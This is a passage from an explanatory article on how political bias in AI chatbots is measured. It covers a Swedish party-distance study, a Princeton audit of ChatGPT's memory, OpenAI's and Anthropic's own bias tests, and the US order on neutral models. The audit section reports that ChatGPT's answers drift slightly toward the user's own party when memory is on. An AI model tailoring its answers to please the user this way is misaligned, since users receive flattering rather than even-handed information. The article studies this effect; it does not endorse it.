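The other five models averaged 0.83. The voting advice applications had already recorded each party's position on the same proposals as −2, −1, 1 or 2. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions, and the table gives some of these distances.

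| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, although Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Chalmers University of Technology press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the results as evidence that the models usually ended up in the middle of Swedish politics.

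The evidence for that reading is weak. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would have a position of 0 on every proposal, and its distance from any party would be between 1 and 2, depending only on how strongly the party felt. Every distance in the table lies in that range. A party can therefore be closest because it answered "agree" more often than "completely agree", rather than because a model shares its views.

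The neutral prompts also invited support, as in the example Bruinsma and colleagues give, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model wrote mostly critical texts about any of the 107 issues, even though the issues included leaving the European Union and leaving NATO. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender (0.83) and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), which the researchers describe as opposite in direction. A model that supports both left-wing and right-wing proposals will score in the middle, even if it would show a slant under other prompts.

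Comparisons between the models are more informative, because each received the same prompts. GPT usually wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, compared with 11 for DeepSeek and nine for Grok. Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. Its texts favored making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, with a position of 1.22, while the other models averaged −0.03. These numbers depend on Gemini's labels, which the researchers had not finished checking by hand on a sample of 540 texts.

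### 160 users' own accounts

All these tests questioned a model that knew nothing about the person asking. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit that used the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The researchers recruited the users in the last days before the American midterm elections. A browser extension sent political questions through each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

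ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated each question to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to 3 (favouring the Republicans). On average, an answer with memory differed from one without by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other. That is about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

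With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. It recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial change in tone or sources, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. They call these results preliminary.

The effect is small, and an ordinary audit would miss it. Suppose memory moves answers 0.1 points to the left for 80 Democrats and 0.1 points to the right for 80 Republicans. The average over all 160 users does not change, even though every user gets a more agreeable answer.

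### Why the verdicts differ

The Washington Post's test and the Swedish one both included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. In the Post's test, 70% of DeepSeek's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, but in the Swedish test it was not significantly closer to any party than to another. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the national political centre, the task or the rater.

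A chatbot's left-right score depends on where the political centre is taken to be. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers included support for a single-payer healthcare system. In Sweden, where taxes already fund most health care, the same answer would be weak evidence of a model leaning left or right. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden's more left-leaning politics may explain why their results differ from those of IssueBench.

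But the task also changed, and that alone was probably enough to produce much of the difference. The Swedish prompts tended to produce support for whatever was proposed. When the researchers asked for texts against a proposal, each model wrote them at least 97% of the time on average. In the questionnaire experiment, the same model reversed its position on about a third of the statements when the task changed from multiple choice to an essay, even though the country stayed the same.

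The rater's influence is harder to estimate. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often label neutral news articles left-leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model judge with this fault would make balanced chatbots look left-leaning. IssueBench and the Swedish study avoid part of the problem by asking the judge only whether a text supports a named policy, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as left.

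Models differ clearly within a single test. The Washington Post used the same questions and labels for Gemini and GPT-5.5, and one-sided left-leaning answers made up 7% of Gemini's answers and 80% of GPT-5.5's. In the American tests, models lean left fairly consistently. This fits the left lean that auditors found in open English corpora, though none of these tests traces an answer to its training text.

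To separate the causes, researchers could have several models write about the same proposals in Swedish and English, once with a neutral heading and once with a request for arguments. They could then compare each text with the positions of Swedish and American parties, and have Swedish judges, American judges and language models rate it. Changing one factor at a time would show which one affects the score most.

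### What OpenAI and Anthropic count as neutral

The companies that make chatbots have published tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from an emotionally charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
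- amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a valid reason.

An answer is therefore neutral if the user's slant does not change its substance and it avoids all five faults. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged questions a moderate amount, with charged liberal questions producing the most. The score measures the size of an answer's bias but not its direction, so a model that always errs to the left can get the same score as one that errs equally in both directions.

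OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The rate on political questions could be much higher. For example, if one answer in 100 concerned politics and one in 200 of those were slanted, the overall share would be 0.005%. The company attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. It excluded answers that use web search from the test, although the choice of sources can also introduce slant.

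Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests. One might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the model helps with both in similar depth and with equally strong evidence. In 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the models got these scores for even-handedness:

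| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Neutrality here means serving both sides equally. A model can do this and still lean left when a user asks an open question. IssueBench makes a similar distinction between a model's usual stance and its willingness to argue for another one. For example, Grok 4 was even-handed in 96% of pairs, but 40% of the later Grok 4.3's answers to the Washington Post contained only left-leaning arguments.

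Anthropic tested its own models with their usual system prompt, a set of instructions that included advice on political balance. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably affect the result. The company also checked its grader, Claude, against GPT-5, whose judgements of even-handedness matched Claude's on 92% of the pairs. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The models were more consistent than the people, but two models with a similar slant could make the same mistakes.

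### The American order on neutral models

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

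The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. This wording leaves two large gaps. It doesn't cover slant that a model picked up from its corpus unintentionally, and it may allow deliberate slant if the developer discloses it. The order also names only DEI as an example of dogma, which directs attention to one side's ideas.

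The current guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the ban on favouring dogmas but drops the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They can also request system prompts, bias test results and details of changes made to comply with another country's rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the guidance as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless OMB extends it.

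OMB mentions prompt pairs as one way to test for bias, but it doesn't require a particular test or set a passing score. Hall, who helped run the survey of 10,000 Americans, complains in *AI's Political Architecture*, on freesystems, that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias. So a seller could choose the published method that makes its model look best.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the reliance on sellers' own evaluations and calls for independent ones. She adds that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most large developers already had contracts. A coalition that included her organisation had warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing the chatbot's claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, but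 agencies continued to use it.

### Balance against accuracy

The order calls for truth as well as neutrality, but a model can score as slanted because its answers are true. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions have factual answers, 25 of which favor the left and 15 the right. The other 60 are about values. A model that gets every fact right and presents both sides of every value question would appear to lean left by ten points. A different choice of factual questions could make the same model appear to lean right.

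*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* reports that reward models trained for truthfulness still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, even though the researchers had removed the few political examples from the training data. Across 13,855 pairs of political statements, the lean appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four training collections, and it was usually stronger in larger models.

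People who put accuracy first can argue that such a lean may be a side effect of getting facts right. A rule requiring equal treatment even on factual questions would reward the "both-sidesism" that Fisher and colleagues describe. It would also let a party influence the score by disputing a settled fact, which would turn it into a two-sided question. Hall accepts part of this argument, and told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh readers' perceptions of slant.

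The reward models' preferences do not follow the facts. The left lean was especially strong on labour unions, climate and energy, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Basic facts about science and everyday life do not settle disputes about unions or the death penalty, so the models must have relied on something other than truth. Word patterns in the training statements explained the lean for only one of the four collections. The models may have picked up associations in pretraining, or GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may have made one side's less convincing. The researchers leave the cause open.

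Accuracy also doesn't justify one-sided answers to questions of value. No fact alone establishes that the state should never execute a murderer, so a model that presents only the case against the death penalty is no more truthful than one that presents both sides. Rozado recommends that models be accurate about facts and neutral on most normative questions within the law.

That division works only if someone can separate facts from values, and many questions contain both. Evidence can help settle whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for better pay is a value judgment. A test could score the two parts separately. Experts would check the first against the evidence, and readers from both sides would judge the second, as in Stray and colleagues' measure of balanced approval. An answer that correctly reported the research on jobs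 but ignored small employers' concerns would then score well on the first part and badly on the second.

Readers may not separate the parts, however. Hall and his co-authors plan to test answers to questions with clear facts, and he suspects people could see even a plain statement of fact as biased. If they do, public ratings would be unsuitable for the factual part of the score.
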